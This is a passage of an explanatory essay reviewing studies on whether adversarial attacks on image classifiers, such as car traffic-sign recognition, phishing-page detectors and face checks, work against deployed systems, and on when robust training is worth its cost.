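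| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 patterns worked | 0 of 8 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the two patterns that worked did so in all three runs, so Car 2's stop-sign function was more vulnerable to them than the research detectors had been. Wang and colleagues reported this to the car's manufacturer.

Some of the 28 failures are weak evidence, because a pattern that works 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The original code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Their version of FTE fooled six other research detectors in 35.7% of frames, compared with 89.8% in the original paper, so the original might have done better on the cars too.

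Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate assumes that every car of a brand behaves like the one model tested. It also includes the sales of a fifth brand, which is on the list only to keep the other four anonymous.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory of detected signs was protecting them from attacks. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded every time as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops a detection within about three seconds, but these three cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

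Suppose a car makes m separate attempts to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds on attempt i with probability f_i. An attack that hides a real sign has to succeed on every attempt, because the car stores the sign in memory after a single detection, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a fake sign has to succeed only once.

hiding succeeds = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

faking succeeds = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

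Suppose a classifier processes five frames and an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each. Hiding an object in all five frames works 3.1% of the time, while faking one in at least one frame works 96.9% of the time. Research papers usually report the average success rate over frames, which is 50% in both cases.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to rescore the published attacks. With full access to the detector, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. For SIB, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. On unfamiliar detectors, SIB's estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

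Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the outcomes are independent, but a pattern that fails at 20 metres in a certain light will probably also fail at 15 metres in the same light. Hiding is therefore likely to be easier than the formula predicts, and faking is likely to be harder.

Memory also can't explain why the results differed across the four cars. Car 1 no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested, yet it resisted all six patterns. Car 2 kept signs in memory for a minute and was the only one fooled. The slow driving also gave the cars more chances to detect each sign, since a car takes six times as long to reach a sign at 5 miles per hour as at 30. The same patterns might hide signs more often at normal speeds.

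A later test is consistent with the prediction that faking is easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests with fake signs placed in front of cars or beside their path, with ten runs for each scenario. The cars, from two leading brands, displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of runs. The contrast with 6.67% is only suggestive because the cars and the attack were different. Both studies measured what the car displayed, which is not the same as how it drove.

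### Classifier errors and system errors

Like a car's memory, other defences around a classifier can let a system work correctly after the classifier has made mistakes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines content, and that is where Facebook mainly uses the kind of deep network that researchers attack.

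A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. The first layer is also designed to stop anyone who sends many queries in a short time, and Square Attack may need 5,000 queries for a single image.

A person can also catch an error that the classifier missed. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of real phishing pages (imitations of a company's website made to steal passwords) that had evaded a commercial image-based detector. Most were so badly made that a visitor would probably become suspicious. But when the researchers showed 126 people a selection of good and bad ones, without mentioning phishing, the best pages deceived nearly everyone.

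A deployed system can also fail when its classifier labels the image correctly. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that resizes an image before classification. Resizing changes what the image shows, and the classifier then correctly labels the resized image. Robust accuracy would not measure this weakness, because the benchmark feeds the attacker's image directly to the network.

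### What phishers did to their images

To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues examined another set of phishing pages from a security company. The company's detector combines several image classifiers for logos, page layout and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so they went to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

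| Change to the page | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name altered within the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Repeated or overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several changes. None of these changes requires a gradient or any knowledge of machine learning. Phishers have used some of them for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Some may be accidental, since carelessly copying a website can also blur its logo.

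The way the researchers chose the pages could have hidden more sophisticated attacks. A successful gradient attack would tend to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never reach the uncertain pile. The researchers also picked out candidates by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients even on the pages they studied. When they addressed whether real attackers compute gradients in a 2023 talk, their answer was "We cannot prove it (yet)." They also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples.

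### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Several years earlier, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that the usual benchmark doesn't describe any plausible attacker.

1. A claim about security needs a realistic attacker, with a goal and stated limits. Most papers on defences instead hand the attacker a random test image and allow only small changes to it.
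2. Real attackers have other limits. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a film of a television screen. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who is banned from a building can wear any disguise that doesn't alarm the guards.
3. Attackers prefer cheap methods. Knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise, works in any light and defeats every classifier. A driver avoiding speed cameras would do better with a plate cover than with a subtly altered number plate, which might still fail when a person checks the photograph.
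4. Attackers who can try many images don't have to alter any of them. Every classifier makes some ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can keep submitting normal images until one gets through. Adversarial training usually makes these mistakes more common.
5. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found none. They concluded that robustness to small changes lacks a strong security motivation.

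They also showed that a small-norm defence may give little protection against an attacker with more freedom. The adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues had withstood many attempts to break it within its l-infinity bound, but its accuracy fell to 0% when an attack could change the background freely while leaving the digit readable. Even randomly drawn lines across the image usually fooled it, after a median of six tries.

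Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of the fourth step. He argued that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than how easy they are to find and repeat, and whether they also work on other models. An attack like FGSM finds errors that make up a negligible share of all possible images, but it finds them almost every time. A robust network with slightly more ordinary errors could therefore still be safer.

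The examples also don't fully support the conclusion. They show that small-norm robustness is far from sufficient for security. But an attacker who is free to make any change can also make small ones, so the examples show that this robustness is unnecessary only where attackers can't use small changes, as on a road, or have an easier attack available.

The main reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that small-norm attacks are worth studying even without the security claim. If a slight change to an image alters a network's answer but not a person's, the reason is worth understanding whether or not any criminal exploits it. Goodfellow defended the work on these grounds, as basic research that might later help security. Gilmer and colleagues report in their paper that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small-norm attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that solutions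 would carry over to harder problems.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) similarly advise most companies against building robust models for now, but consider the research scientifically important as a way to study what networks learn and why. That is a sound reason to do the research, but it doesn't support papers that present higher robust accuracy as protection for cars or face recognition.

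### Demonstrations and documented misuse

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight frequently cited "real-world" attacks on machine learning, three of which involved face recognition. One was a laboratory demonstration in which a printed patch on a hat stopped a system from recognising the wearer. The patch worked much less well on other systems, and a guard would notice it. Another was a leak of a face-recognition service's code and training data, which could have helped attackers but was not itself an attack on the classifier.

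In the third case, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face check, then issued false invoices worth $77 million. The fake faces were meant to look like the people whose identities had been stolen, so the system may have matched them correctly. The check failed because it treated a match as proof that the person was present, and a network with perfect robust accuracy could have failed in the same way.

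The evidence on other image systems is similarly uneven.

| System | Demonstrations | Documented misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cameras | Altered and fake signs, by researchers | None in these studies |
| Face recognition | Patch on a hat | Tax fraud with deepfakes |
| Content filters | Background changes and lines, on a digit classifier | Cropped and refilmed video, image spam, altered phishing pages |
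| Licence-plate readers | A proposal for altered plates | None in these studies |

Attacks may have occurred even where a cell is empty, because an attacker who succeeds has no reason to publish the method and the operator may never notice. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, suggest sprays and covers as the likely way to defeat license plate cameras, but they don't document any cases.

Later papers can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese for the claim and concerns network traffic, not images.

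Attackers may have more access than this record suggests. Anyone who buys a product that contains a classifier can try to extract the network, which would let them compute gradients as easily as a researcher can. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found that 41% of phone apps using machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

### Are robust classifiers in use?

There seems to be no public record of an adversarially trained image classifier in a commercial product. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies rarely say how they train their networks. The four cars in Wang and colleagues' study could contain such networks, and only the manufacturers would know. The closest case in Raff and colleagues' review is Cylance, an antivirus product. Customers could reverse-engineer it and learn how to disguise malware, and the fix reportedly included robust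 machine learning. In a 2020 survey cited in the review, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

Raff and colleagues give a simple rule for when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every error costs the same and training costs nothing extra, the robust model breaks even when

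A × p = z

If a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of its inputs are attacks, robust training reduces overall accuracy when it lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by more than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation assumes that every attack fools the original model and that the robustly trained model has no higher an error rate on attacked inputs than on unattacked ones.

The WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 has a robust accuracy of 67.3%, but its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower than the ordinary version's. It makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 3.4% of images are attacks of the kind it was trained to resist. If an error on an attacked image is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one image in 2,900.

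Few operators know how often attackers target them, so Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If reviewers checked about 8,600 images and found no attacks, an operator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 2,900 images is an attack, provided that the reviewers could recognise one.
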